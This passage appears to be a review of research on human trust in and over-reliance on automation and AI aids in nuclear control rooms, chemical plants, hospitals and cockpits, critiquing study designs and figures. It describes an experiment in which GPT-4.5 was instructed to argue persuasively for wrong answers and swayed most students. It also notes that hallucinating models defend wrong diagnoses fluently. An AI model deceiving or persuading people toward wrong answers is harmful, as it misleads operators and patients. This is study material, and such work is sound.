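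A colleague can repair trust in ways that a pump controller cannot. An operator who has misread a gauge can apologise, explain what happened and take more care next time. The apology helps restore trust because it signals that the operator has understood the mistake, and because making another after apologising would be embarrassing.

A language model can produce the same apology in seconds, but the words don't show that anything has changed. The model may repeat the error in the next conversation unless the software stores the correction or engineers retrain it. The operator cannot tell whether the fault was temporary or lasting. An apology suggests that it was temporary and has been fixed, so the operator could start trusting the aid again without good reason.

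### Responsibility

Lewandowsky and colleagues suggested that people delegated differently because operators may feel solely responsible for what an automatic controller does but share responsibility with a human partner. This should make people check machines more carefully than colleagues. Feeling responsible may not be enough in practice, since the students who inspected circuit boards with a robot said they were trying hard and still missed more defects.

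A colleague who shares responsibility also has something to lose. Mayer and colleagues point out that people can cooperate without trusting each other if someone will punish bad behaviour. An operator who reports a reading without looking at the gauge risks losing their licence and reputation, so a supervisor needs less trust to accept the reading. An AI faces no such penalty, and although its vendor may, the penalty would come long after the supervisor had to decide whether to accept the reading.

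Risk also affects reliance on automation, though not consistently. Yamani and colleagues cite one study in which high risk led people to rely on automation more than on human teammates, and another in which it reduced their trust in automation and their use of it. Nobody had yet studied how the risks of nuclear operation affect trust in language models.

### When the machine can argue

Unlike the controllers in the pasteurisation plant experiments, the assistant tested in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) could argue for its answers. In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, logic, probability and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively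 as possible. Depending on the group, the model argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The researchers told students the correct answer after each conversation.

In the fifth conversation, the model always disagreed with the student. It persuaded 95% of the students for whom it had been right in all four earlier conversations and 61% of those for whom it had been wrong in all four. The second group rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at only 2.5 out of 7. Students had little confidence on the fifth question, and about 40% would have switched by chance, so 61% is less extreme than it sounds, but it is still high for an adviser that had always been wrong.

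In a second experiment, 128 students were not shown the correct answers. The model's record then made no difference. It persuaded 90% of students when it had always been right and 89% when it had always been wrong.

The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test because the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with it, while others saw only a one-line hint giving an answer without reasons. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer.

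| | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, students told the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, students not told | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, students told the correct answers | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, students not told | 19% | 16% |

Without the correct answers, the differences between a good and a bad record were too small to distinguish from chance. Conversation was far more persuasive than the hint, at 42% overall compared with 17%. An aid that fluently explains a wrong diagnosis may therefore be more dangerous than one that only displays it. According to other experiments cited in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), expressions of uncertainty change how much people rely on a language model, and citations can increase their trust even when the source only weakly supports the claim.

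These results fit the older research better than they first appear to. People running a pasteurisation plant could see within moments whether the pump was working properly, so they had the feedback that Jones and colleagues withheld from some of their students. In both settings, trust followed performance when people could see it. Crews get this feedback in a training simulator, where the instructor knows the real fault. In their own plant, they may not learn for hours or days whether a diagnosis was right, and for much routine advice they may never find out.

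In a fourth experiment, students followed the language model 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. A good record also helped the model more than it helped people. However, the human advisers were other participants, not experts or familiar colleagues, and some of the gap may be due to the model's better arguments rather than greater trust. The experiment therefore cannot show that an operator would follow an AI over a supervisor they had known for ten years.

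There are other reasons for caution in applying these numbers to a plant. The students had no gauges to consult and nothing at stake, and no plant would instruct its aid to mislead the crew. But a model that hallucinates a diagnosis can defend it as fluently as one instructed to deceive, and the students could not tell the two apart. Those with the consistently wrong assistant rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. In Lee and See's terms, they could see that its performance was poor but could not judge its purpose.

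### Who vouches for a colleague, and who for an AI

Crew members have some reason to trust a new operator before they have worked together. Lee and See, drawing on the psychologist Roderick Kramer, note that people trust engineers as a class because of the education and regulation the role requires. A US reactor operator has passed a written examination and an operating test for a particular plant, and must take regular training and further tests to keep the licence. By working together, crew members also learn things a licence does not show, such as who speaks up early and who goes quiet under pressure.

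An AI can have similar backing. Yamani and colleagues cite the view that a system's trustworthiness comes partly from guidelines, certification agencies and regulators such as the NRC. But an examination of a person remains informative for years because people change slowly, whereas a software supplier can replace a model overnight and keep the same name and screen. Research also goes out of date this way, since OpenAI has retired the version of GPT-4.5 that Jones and colleagues tested.

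A plant could keep one version of the aid fixed and test it on a large set of simulated accidents before crews use it. If the scenarios were representative and the aid got every one right, the plant would need 149 of them to show with 95% confidence that the aid's error rate was below 2%, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. Examiners test a person on only a few accidents because they assume that someone who handles those well, and can explain why, understands the plant and will cope with others, but this is less safe to assume of a language model.

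After an update, the old results no longer strictly apply. Engineers would have to rerun the tests and tell crews which kinds of advice had become better or worse. Because the updated aid would look the same, operators' experience with the old version could otherwise mislead them. A crew that had learned over two years to ignore the aid's warnings about one pump might go on ignoring them after the new version had corrected the fault. It would be worse if the update introduced an error into advice that the crew had long since stopped checking.

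### Whether trust scores predict reliance

The easiest way to study trust in an aid is to ask operators to rate it, and many evaluations do this, including simulator studies by the NRC. Evidence is mixed on whether operators who give a high score follow the aid and those who give a low score check it.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) measured both trust and behaviour in people who checked facts with an AI's help. Those who trusted the AI more followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so trust scores accounted for only 18% of the variation in agreement. Within each group that saw the same kind of explanation, the correlation was negative, between −0.17 and −0.35, although the weakest of these could be due to chance. The overall correlation could still be positive if some kinds of explanation raised both trust and agreement for everyone who saw them. A plant normally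 gives all its operators the same display, and therefore the same kind of explanation, so the correlation within groups may be more relevant there.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same figures but calls the ratings "subjective reliance", which blurs the distinction between attitude and behaviour that the questionnaire was supposed to test.

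*Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which a person's propensity to trust did not predict reliance on an AI. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored as complacent about automation on a questionnaire detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored as less complacent detected only 18.7%. Using the questionnaire to select watchful operators would therefore have favored the people who missed more failures. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the circumstances.

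People can rely more on a source they trust less. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had little trust in AI because of its hallucinations and weak mathematics, but they relied on it heavily because it was socially easier to approach. They consulted human experts less, although they trusted them more.

The experiments with GPT-4.5 show the same gap. When students did not learn the correct answers, those with a consistently wrong assistant rated it as wrong more often than those with a consistently right one did, but they followed it just as readily.

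Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues (2023) warn in *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* that people asked to rate their trust in "the team" may not count the AI as a member. Telling them to include it may itself change how they see the AI.

Questionnaires can still help researchers understand why operators ignore an aid or whether they would accept it. But to estimate how often operators will follow wrong advice, researchers have to give them wrong advice and record what they do.

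## Experiments on reliance in nuclear and process control rooms

Experiments in simulated nuclear and chemical control rooms have tended to include either wrong advice from an aid or a comparison group that worked without the aid, but not both. Many of the participants were students.

### Students at the reactor controls

Much of the NRC's guidance on control-room design is based on research from other fields, such as aviation and defence. In 2012, the agency therefore started a project to run experiments on a simulator of its own. It now has one simulator at its headquarters in Maryland and another at the University of Central Florida. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, describes Experiments 6 and 7, the first in the series to include automation.

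In both experiments, a student with no nuclear experience played a reactor operator, while two researchers followed a script as the senior operator and the second reactor operator. They worked through an adapted emergency procedure for a loss of all alternating-current power, which stops most of a plant's pumps. For each step, a screen showed the instruction and the automation's own answer. The procedure had three kinds of task:

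- checking, which meant finding an instrument or control and confirming once that it was in the required state
- detection, which meant watching an instrument for a change
- response, which meant finding a control and opening or shutting it

Students also had to monitor 12 gauges and tap any that fell below 20%, which happened ten times in each scenario. The researchers had decided in advance which of the automation's answers would be wrong, so it was not AI.

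In Experiment 6, 45 students worked with two levels of automation, the third and fourth on the NRC's general scale. Under management by consent, the automation waited for the student to approve or overrule each answer. Under management by exception, it went ahead unless the student overruled it within a set time. The automation was right on 23 of the 25 steps, and both wrong answers came in checking tasks. The researchers told the students the automation was highly reliable but not perfect.

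Students responded faster under management by exception, averaging 7.3 seconds compared with 8.8. They also felt more rushed, rating the time pressure at 28 out of 100 compared with 19. Watkins and colleagues think that tracking the deadline for overruling the automation may have added to the load. Some brain and heart measurements also pointed to more effort at the higher level of automation, although designers usually add automation to reduce effort.

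Trust hardly differed between the two levels, averaging in the mid-50s for both on a questionnaire scored from 12 to 84. Watkins and colleagues call this undertrust because the automation was right about 90% of the time. However, the score is not a percentage, and nobody has established which score would suit a machine of that reliability. Undertrust would have led students to reject many of the automation's right answers, but the researchers did not report whether this happened.

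Both levels included the same number of wrong answers, so the experiment could have shown whether students miss more of them when automation proceeds by default. But it measured performance only by reaction time, and a student who accepts a wrong answer without looking may well be faster than one who catches it. Watkins and colleagues plausibly warn that faster responses may come with lower accuracy and poorer situation awareness, but Experiment 6 measured neither.

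### Six wrong answers in every scenario

Experiment 7 came closer to measuring reliance. Its 31 students all worked under management by consent, so they had to approve or reject each answer. The researchers added 20 power-change steps, in which the automation proposed how fast to change the plant's output. Students had to accept any rate below 50 megawatts per minute and reject any above it.

Each student completed two scenarios. In the easier one, the automation put a blue box around the exact instrument or control that the student needed. In the harder one, the box surrounded a cluster, and the student had to find the right instrument or control within it. The automation was wrong on six of the 45 steps in each scenario, making it 87% accurate.

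The table shows averages across both scenarios. The researchers use "dependence" to mean how often students followed the automation, not dependence between errors as in HRA.

| Task | Steps | Wrong answers from the automation | Students' accuracy | Reported "dependence" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | 17 | 2 | 94% | 94% |
| Detection | 4 | 1 | 83% | 47% |
| Response | 4 | 1 | 92% | 74% |
| Power change | 20 | 2 | 97% | 97% |
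| Watching the gauges | 10 drops | No automation | 58% | Not applicable |

For checking and power changes, dependence and accuracy are the same because the researchers calculated them in the same way. For checking, the formula is:

"dependence" = (right answers accepted + wrong answers rejected) / 17

The dependence score rises when a student rejects a wrong answer, even though that is the opposite of following the automation. A student who accepted all 17 answers, 15 of them right, would score 15/17, or 88%. A student who accepted the 15 right answers and rejected the two wrong ones would score 100%, and so would be rated as more dependent on the automation despite being more careful.

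Watkins and colleagues suggest that high dependence may have contributed to the high accuracy on checking and power changes, but dependence and accuracy are the same measurement on these two tasks. They also found that students' trust scores were only weakly related to dependence. For these tasks, this finding shows only that trust was weakly related to accuracy.

Measuring over-reliance requires counting the wrong answers that students accepted. The researchers defined this count, calling it "false alarms", and used it in some of their calculations, but did not publish the totals. The accuracy figures still give a possible range. Students made an average of 0.95 errors on the 17 checking steps. If every error was accepting a wrong answer, they accepted an average of 0.95 of the two wrong answers, or 47%. If every error was rejecting a right answer, they accepted none. The same calculation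 for power changes gives a range from zero to 27%.

The students therefore caught at least half of the wrong answers in checking and nearly three-quarters of the wrong power-change rates, which rules out blind acceptance. But an HRA analyst estimating the probability that an operator accepts a wrong answer would still have to choose between almost zero and almost one in two.

Even the true count might be too favourable for a diagnostic aid, because the researchers had warned the students that the automation would sometimes be wrong, and its errors were easy to spot. A student could compare a proposed rate with the limit of 50, or check whether a valve was open. But an operator who doubts a diagnosis may have to weigh a dozen readings that each fit several faults.

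### What the other scores measured

For detection and response, the researchers instead counted a student as dependent for giving a correct answer on the procedure screen, where the automation's answer appeared, but not for acting correctly on the control panel. In detection tasks, the automation reported only after the student had watched the instrument for five minutes and waited another ten seconds. A student who noticed the change sooner and tapped the instrument did not need the report. The low score of 47% may therefore reflect the automation's timing as much as any reluctance to rely on it.

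The change between scenarios is more informative. Dependence in detection rose from 41% when the box marked the exact instrument to 52% when it marked a cluster. The difference was statistically significant, but it came from only four steps per scenario. Students may have waited for the automation more often when the instrument was harder to find.

The score for response tasks has a different problem. It was 78% in the easier scenario, but only three of the automation's four answers were right. The researchers define the score as counting only agreement with right answers, which would limit it to 75%, so some other kind of response must have been counted.

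Watkins and colleagues suggest that HRA methods could include dependence on automation as a PSF that varies by task, and they contrast about 47% for detection with about 94% for checking. But one figure is how often students answered on one screen, and the other is how often they were right. The idea is reasonable, since people probably rely on an aid more for some tasks than for others, but a multiplier would have to come from a count of accepted errors.

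### Trust after the errors

The researchers expected the six errors to reduce students' trust, especially in the harder scenario. Trust scores did not differ significantly between the scenarios, and Watkins and colleagues conclude that occasional failures had little effect on trust in the short term. However, both scenarios contained six errors, so comparing them cannot show whether errors reduce trust. That would have required a scenario without errors or a trust rating from before the first error.

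The researchers also asked students about their general attitudes to automation before the experiment. In the easier scenario, students who expected automation to perform extremely well accepted more of the wrong power-change rates (correlation 0.47). This is the most direct sign of over-reliance in the experiment, but it disappeared in the harder scenario (correlation −0.05). It is also one of 180 correlations between attitudes and performance, about nine of which would pass the usual significance test by chance if attitudes had no effect.

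In both scenarios, students who said they intended to rely on automation were better at noticing the gauges. Watkins and colleagues suggest that confidence in the automation left these students more attention for the gauges. If so, relying on an aid for one task can improve performance on another, and an experiment that counts only accepted errors would miss this.

As a group, however, the students missed about four in ten gauge drops, even though they rated their overall workload at only about 17 out of 100 and so evidently had time to look. Nothing prompted them to watch the gauges, so the misses resemble omission errors. But neither experiment had a group without automation, so the students might have missed just as many without it. Watkins and colleagues worry more about boredom than overload, particularly in future plants where one operator may have to watch several reactors.

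The simulator was also simpler than a plant. To give every student the same experience, the researchers removed the physical model that normally makes the instruments respond to one another. After a real crew shuts the wrong valve, a flow or level soon changes, which gives them a second chance to notice the mistake. The students did not have that chance, and no colleague could speak up freely because the other two crew members were following a script.

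### The formaldehyde plant

Researchers in Turin and Dublin tested an actual AI aid on a simulated chemical plant. The plant makes 10,000 kilograms of formaldehyde solution an hour from methanol and air. If air enters the methanol tank, the mixture can become flammable, and the reactor can overheat. The simulator has 80 alarms, many of which can go off together.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe the design of the main study. Its 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with some more experienced engineers and professors. Each belonged to one of four groups, which had progressively more support:

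| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the same colour | On paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

All participants worked through three faults of increasing difficulty. In the first, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and they had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and they had to switch to a slow backup while reducing a pump's power. In the third, the temperature controller failed. The manual control for the cooling water did not work either, so they had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating until a field operator fixed the problem.

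The aid combined two techniques. A probabilistic model, built from expert knowledge of the plant, estimated which fault was present and chose the action with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of an action = sum over all faults of (probability of the fault × value of the action if that fault is present)

If the chosen action involved setting a control, a second program proposed the exact value. This program was trained on the simulator by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. As a safeguard, the aid showed the exact value only if it was within a range that the probabilistic model rated as suitable. Otherwise, it showed only the range. The aid could identify the cause of a problem before the first alarm, and it gave a shorter version of the procedure.

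### Faster responses and lower awareness

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared participants with and without the aid. Both groups had on-screen procedures, so they appear to be the third and fourth groups of the larger study rather than a separate sample. The paper gives a total of 47 participants, but its group sizes of 23 and 25 add up to 48.

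Participants with the aid reacted faster, brought the plant back to normal sooner and followed the prescribed actions more accurately than those without it. They also had fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. However, the time saved did not clearly make the plant safer, since consequences such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor were nearly the same in both groups.

The group with the aid scored lower on both measures of situation awareness. Abbas and colleagues report this in their results and discussion, but they write in the abstract and conclusion that awareness increased. The results are more reliable than those summaries, though the evidence is weaker than it appears.

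For one measure, researchers asked participants questions during the task and scored the answers from 1 to 5. Participants without the aid were asked which alarm needed attention first and why it had gone off, while those with the aid were asked what its suggestion was about and whether it was clear what they should do. Those with the aid also got their first question as early as the second minute, compared with about the sixth for most others. Because the questions and their timing differed, a gap between the groups' scores does not show that one understood the plant better.

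The wording of the questions may also explain why, among participants who had the aid, those who followed its suggestions more closely had higher awareness scores. Abbas and colleagues treat the higher scores as a benefit of engaging with the AI, but people following the suggestions would find it easier to answer questions about them.

The other measure was a questionnaire in which participants rated their own awareness. Amazu and colleagues give the standard formula:

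awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Demand is how much attention the situation requires, and supply is how much the person has to give. Abbas and colleagues print only "demand − supply", which would make a low score a good sign. This is probably a misprint, since they refer to the other paper for details, and another researcher could check using the public data. Under the standard formula, participants with the aid felt less aware of the situation. This fits the concern that people who are given an answer think less about the problem and so learn less about the plant.

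### An aid that was never wrong

Abbas and colleagues treated the aid's suggestions as "ideally optimal" and measured participants partly by how far they departed from those suggestions, so disagreeing with the aid counted as an error. The experiment therefore cannot show whether participants would have noticed wrong advice.

Because the AI was always right, checking its suggestions could only slow participants down, which also affects how to read the comparisons between individuals. Eye-tracking showed that some participants looked mainly at the AI's suggestions, some read only the procedures, and others checked one against the other. One participant who checked recovered the plant more slowly, and with worse consequences, than one who followed the AI and its exact values. If the AI had been wrong once, the participant who checked might have done better than the one who followed it.

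During the third fault, the aid's suggested setting for the cooling system swung up and down as conditions changed, and participants could not keep up while dealing with a flood of alarms. Their accuracy fell and their workload rose. Even correct advice can thus be of little use to a person who has to carry it out by hand. Abbas and colleagues suggest that in such cases the AI could take control after the operator agrees.

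Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) also report, in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, that many participants in the fourth group hardly used the AI aid and preferred the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they didn't have time to work through a procedure. Several did not notice its suggestions at first, and others skipped crucial steps while following them. The paper gives no counts for these behaviours.

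The aid's advice and the procedures often contained the same information in different forms. Participants who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two contradicted each other, then lost trust in the AI and stopped using it. An aid that gives correct advice can thus fail because its wording doesn't match the plant's procedures, and testing its accuracy would not reveal the problem.

The advice was correct, so participants who ignored it under-relied on the aid and lost time it could have saved them. Given what they knew, ignoring it may still have been sensible, because they had worked with the AI for only about an hour, had no record of its accuracy, and had a written procedure beside it. Operators who use an aid for months would have such a record and might use the aid far more.

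Abbas and colleagues compared a participant who followed the AI with one who ignored it and failed to control the plant. The participant who ignored the AI gave it a higher trust score. The researchers suggest that this person thought, in hindsight, that following the AI would have worked better. This is a single case, but it shows why a trust rating given after a task may not explain what the person did during it.

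Participants with paper procedures and coloured alarms rated the help from their procedures slightly higher than the other groups did, so the AI was not the most popular form of support either.

Abbas and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with a diagnostic aid for a nuclear plant. Hsieh and colleagues (2012) trained 32 graduate students, whose backgrounds resembled those of new operators, to identify which abnormal operating procedure a situation required. With the aid, the students made 25% fewer errors and decided 25% faster. These figures measure the benefit of good advice but not the harm that bad advice would do.

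### When automation fails

Automation researchers often claim that failures do more harm at higher levels of automation. When a machine does most of a task, people follow the task less closely and get less practice. If the machine then fails, they have to take over a situation they do not fully understand. Watkins and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) in which people lost more situation awareness after a failure when the level of automation was higher.

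This would not by itself make a lower level safer. The overall error rate depends on how often the automation fails:

overall error rate = (1 − p) × error rate when it works + p × error rate when it fails

Here p is the proportion of occasions on which the automation fails. Suppose that crews with a low level of automation make errors on 2% of occasions when it works and 20% when it fails, and that with a high level the rates are 1% and 50%. The high level is then safer if the automation fails on fewer than about 3% of occasions. If it fails on 10%, roughly the rate in the NRC's experiments, the overall error rate is 5.9% with the high level and 3.8% with the low level. The design with the fewest errors in an experiment with frequent failures may therefore not be the safest one in a plant.

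Some evidence from nuclear settings supports the part of the claim about awareness. Watkins and colleagues cite Qing and colleagues (2021), who found that more automated procedures reduced both workload and situation awareness compared with paper ones. The operators who lost track of their utility's computerised procedures had much the same experience. Neither case shows what happened after a failure.

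The strongest evidence against the claim is the 2009 Halden experiment, in which Jamieson and Skraaning found no decline in performance when licensed crews lost track of the plant's state.

Professional crews may cope better than the participants in laboratory experiments. They know the plant, they have practised taking over, and a member who has lost track can ask a colleague, which a student working alone cannot do. But the experiment's 17 probable cases of lost awareness are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

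The type of failure also matters. Halden's automation paused when it met a problem, so the crew knew that it needed help. An AI aid with a wrong diagnosis would carry on and look the same as usual, so the crew would have to discover the failure before they could cope with it. The Halden result is therefore reassuring about automation that stops, but it provides little evidence on wrong advice presented with confidence.

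### From students to licensed operators

For the NRC's earlier experiments with students, the researchers cut the number of controls on the panels by 43% so that the task would be about as complex for a novice as the full panels are for an operator. When they later repeated the tasks with former operators, the pattern of workload was broadly similar. This supports using students to study workload in simple, step-by-step tasks, but the researchers have not made the same comparison for trust in automation.

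Watkins and colleagues cite research in which experienced operators tended to trust and rely on well-designed automation more. They would also be better at noticing when an answer makes no sense. These effects work in opposite directions, so students could accept wrong advice either more or less often than operators do.

Operators do not always prefer or trust the more efficient option. According to Watkins and colleagues, Huang and colleagues (2006) found that resetting alarms automatically was faster and took less effort, but experienced operators still preferred to do it by hand. Watkins and colleagues also cite Tasset and colleagues (1999), who found that operators trusted the automation more when it was less efficient.

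Licensed crews are scarce, and experiments with them are usually small. Suppose ten crews each receive two wrong diagnoses and accept four of the 20. The estimated acceptance rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%, even if each diagnosis is treated as independent. That is a sevenfold range for the HEP in an HRA calculation. Researchers could include more wrong diagnoses, but the crews would soon learn to distrust the aid and would no longer behave like crews whose aid is nearly always right.

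Repeating the same scenarios at several plants would give more data without making the aid worse. A control group without the aid is just as important, because some crews would misdiagnose the fault anyway. If 20% of crews accept a wrong diagnosis from the aid but 15% reach the same one on their own, the aid accounts for only 5 of those 20 percentage points.

Experiments with doctors and pilots have counted accepted wrong advice more directly. The table sets out how far the control-room experiments go.

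| Experiment | Participants | Was the machine ever wrong? | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watkins and colleagues, Experiment 6 | 45 students | Yes, on 2 of 25 steps | Automation that proceeds by default speeds up responses but adds time pressure | Whether more errors slip through at the higher level |
| Watkins and colleagues, Experiment 7 | 31 students | Yes, on 6 of 45 steps | Students caught at least half of the wrong answers in checking tasks | The exact acceptance rate, or how students would do without automation |
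| Abbas and colleagues, formaldehyde plant | 47 students | No; the researchers treated its advice as optimal | Good advice saves time, but people may feel less aware | Whether people notice wrong advice |
| Amazu and colleagues, formaldehyde plant | 92, mostly students, one group with AI | No; same aid | People may ignore correct advice that seems to conflict with a procedure | How many ignored it, or whether they would after months of use |
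| Halden, 2009 | Licensed crews | It sometimes failed and paused | Crews can cope when automation stops and asks for help | Whether crews catch a wrong diagnosis that looks normal |

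## Experiments on wrong AI advice in hospitals and cockpits

Medical researchers can test wrong advice more easily than control-room researchers can, because they don't need a simulator or a whole crew. They take old cases with known outcomes, attach a misleading recommendation to some of them and ask doctors or nurses for a judgement. Some of these experiments also include cases without an aid, so researchers can measure how many errors the aid adds. Aviation researchers ran similar tests in simulated cockpits in the 1990s and also examined whether a second crew member helps.

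### Nurses and a warning score

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment at the university in which Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to monitor hospital patients remotely. Each participant reviewed ten cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Every case came with a chart of vital signs and laboratory results. In some cases, an AI also estimated, as a percentage, how likely the patient was to need emergency care, marked the relevant data on the chart, or did both.

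Participants were judged to perform well if they worried more about patients who were heading for an emergency than about those who were not. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own account, reports that the most accurate AI predictions improved performance by 53–67% compared with no AI, while the most misleading ones made it 96–120% worse.

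A loss can exceed 100% because the researchers measured how much more concern participants showed for emergency patients than for the others. Suppose that without AI, they rate their concern 3 points higher for emergency patients. A 60% improvement widens that gap to 4.8 points, a 100% loss closes it, and a 120% loss reverses it, so that they rate their concern 0.6 points higher for the other patients. With the worst predictions, participants could hardly tell the two groups apart.

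The AI did badly on some cases that participants found easy without it. Its predictions led them to misjudge those cases too, although the vital signs were on the same screen. Marking the relevant data made no significant difference when participants also saw the prediction. Rayo said that the prediction, a solid red bar, "roundly overwhelmed" the effect of the markings. The researchers suspect that the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient. They do not think that participants were lazy or had decided to leave the judgement to the AI.

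Unlike the control-room experiments, this one combined wrong advice with an unaided comparison, and it had many more participants. It is good evidence that a prominent wrong answer can mislead people who have the contrary evidence in front of them. However, the figures for harm come from the worst predictions, not from typical errors. If every prediction were either very good or very bad, with effects near the middle of the reported ranges, more than about a third would have to be very bad for the AI to lower average performance. Twelve nurses are also too few to show how licensed staff respond, and nobody had to act on a rating or see what happened next.

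### Radiologists with different levels of experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories for how suspicious an image looks. The researchers chose a category to suggest for each mammogram and presented the suggestions as an AI's. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

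| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right, but more than doubled it when the suggestion was wrong. Even so, the most experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. Every group also gave a different answer from the AI on about a fifth of the mammograms where it was right, so the radiologists were not simply copying it.

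The drop from 82.3% to 45.5% cannot be attributed entirely to the AI. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with those of radiologists working without AI. If the very experienced group would have rated 70% of the mammograms correctly unaided, for example, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 25 percentage points, not 37.

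*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine doctors read 20 brain scans with and without AI. The doctors were looking for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the number of readings in which inexperienced doctors called the scan unremarkable fell from 19 of 30 without AI to 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced doctors and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. This shows that some experts can resist a false finding, but the study had too few doctors at each level to show that experts generally do.

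Those were commission errors. Radiologists also make omission errors when an AI fails to mark a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking experiment in which the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% in such cases. The readers looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Alarm filtering could make a crew miss a falling level in the same way.

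### Physicians and language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tests a tool closer to the chatbots that plants now use to search documents. In this randomised trial, some physicians received recommendations with errors, while others received error-free ones. All had training in AI and could choose whether to consult the model. *Trust or Verify?*, which appears to be the registration of the same trial, names the model as ChatGPT-4o.

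*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that the wrong advice still misled the physicians. General training in AI therefore does not protect people enough, even when they are free to ignore the tool. But the comparison group received good advice rather than none, so the gap between the groups combines the harm from wrong answers with the lost benefit of right ones. It cannot show whether a physician is worse off with a faulty model than with no model.

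*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes a larger randomised experiment that included an unaided baseline. Clinicians from 13 US states diagnosed written cases. An accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased AI also explained its answers, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, which was not significantly better than without explanations. The harm from the biased AI without explanations was thus about 2.6 to 3.9 times the benefit from the accurate one.

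Stein also reports that in several studies of decision aids, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6–11% of cases after consulting the aid. These rates are not comparable with the much higher failure rates in the mammogram study. They count only errors by clinicians who were right at first, while the mammogram figures include images that the radiologists would have misread anyway.

Doctors can also gain little from good advice. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 scored 92% on diagnostic cases by itself, while physicians scored 76% with access to it and 74% without. A plant that finds a similar aid highly accurate when tested alone therefore cannot assume that the aid would make its crews much more accurate.

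### The first cockpit experiments

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues began measuring automation bias in the 1990s in work for NASA. *Automation*, Skitka's report to the agency, describes an experiment that tested whether an aid causes omission errors or whether people would miss the same events without it. Eighty students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button as they passed points on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered the red zone.

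Half the students had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for handling them. Of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The researchers told the students that the aid could fail but the map and gauges were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six. On average, students with the aid estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%.

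Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses when the aid worked and about six fewer when it failed. At those rates, the aid would have raised the total number of correct responses as long as it failed in fewer than about 20% of events. This calculation treats every event as equally important, which is reasonable for buttons in a game but not for alarms in a plant.

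In checking tasks, the NRC's students caught at least half of the automation's wrong answers. Skitka's students caught only about a third of the wrong instructions from automation that was about equally accurate. One likely reason is that Skitka's students had to keep following the target with the joystick, whereas the NRC's students approved one step at a time.

### Not looking, or looking and disbelieving

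People might follow a computer's wrong instruction because they never check the gauges, or because they check them but believe the computer. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios, one of them set in a nuclear plant. She asked 61 students to imagine that they were a shift supervisor. For half of them, the computer reported an overheating core and recommended a shutdown, while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges indicated overheating, while the computer reported no problem. The researchers told the students how reliable each source was, either 80% or 90%.

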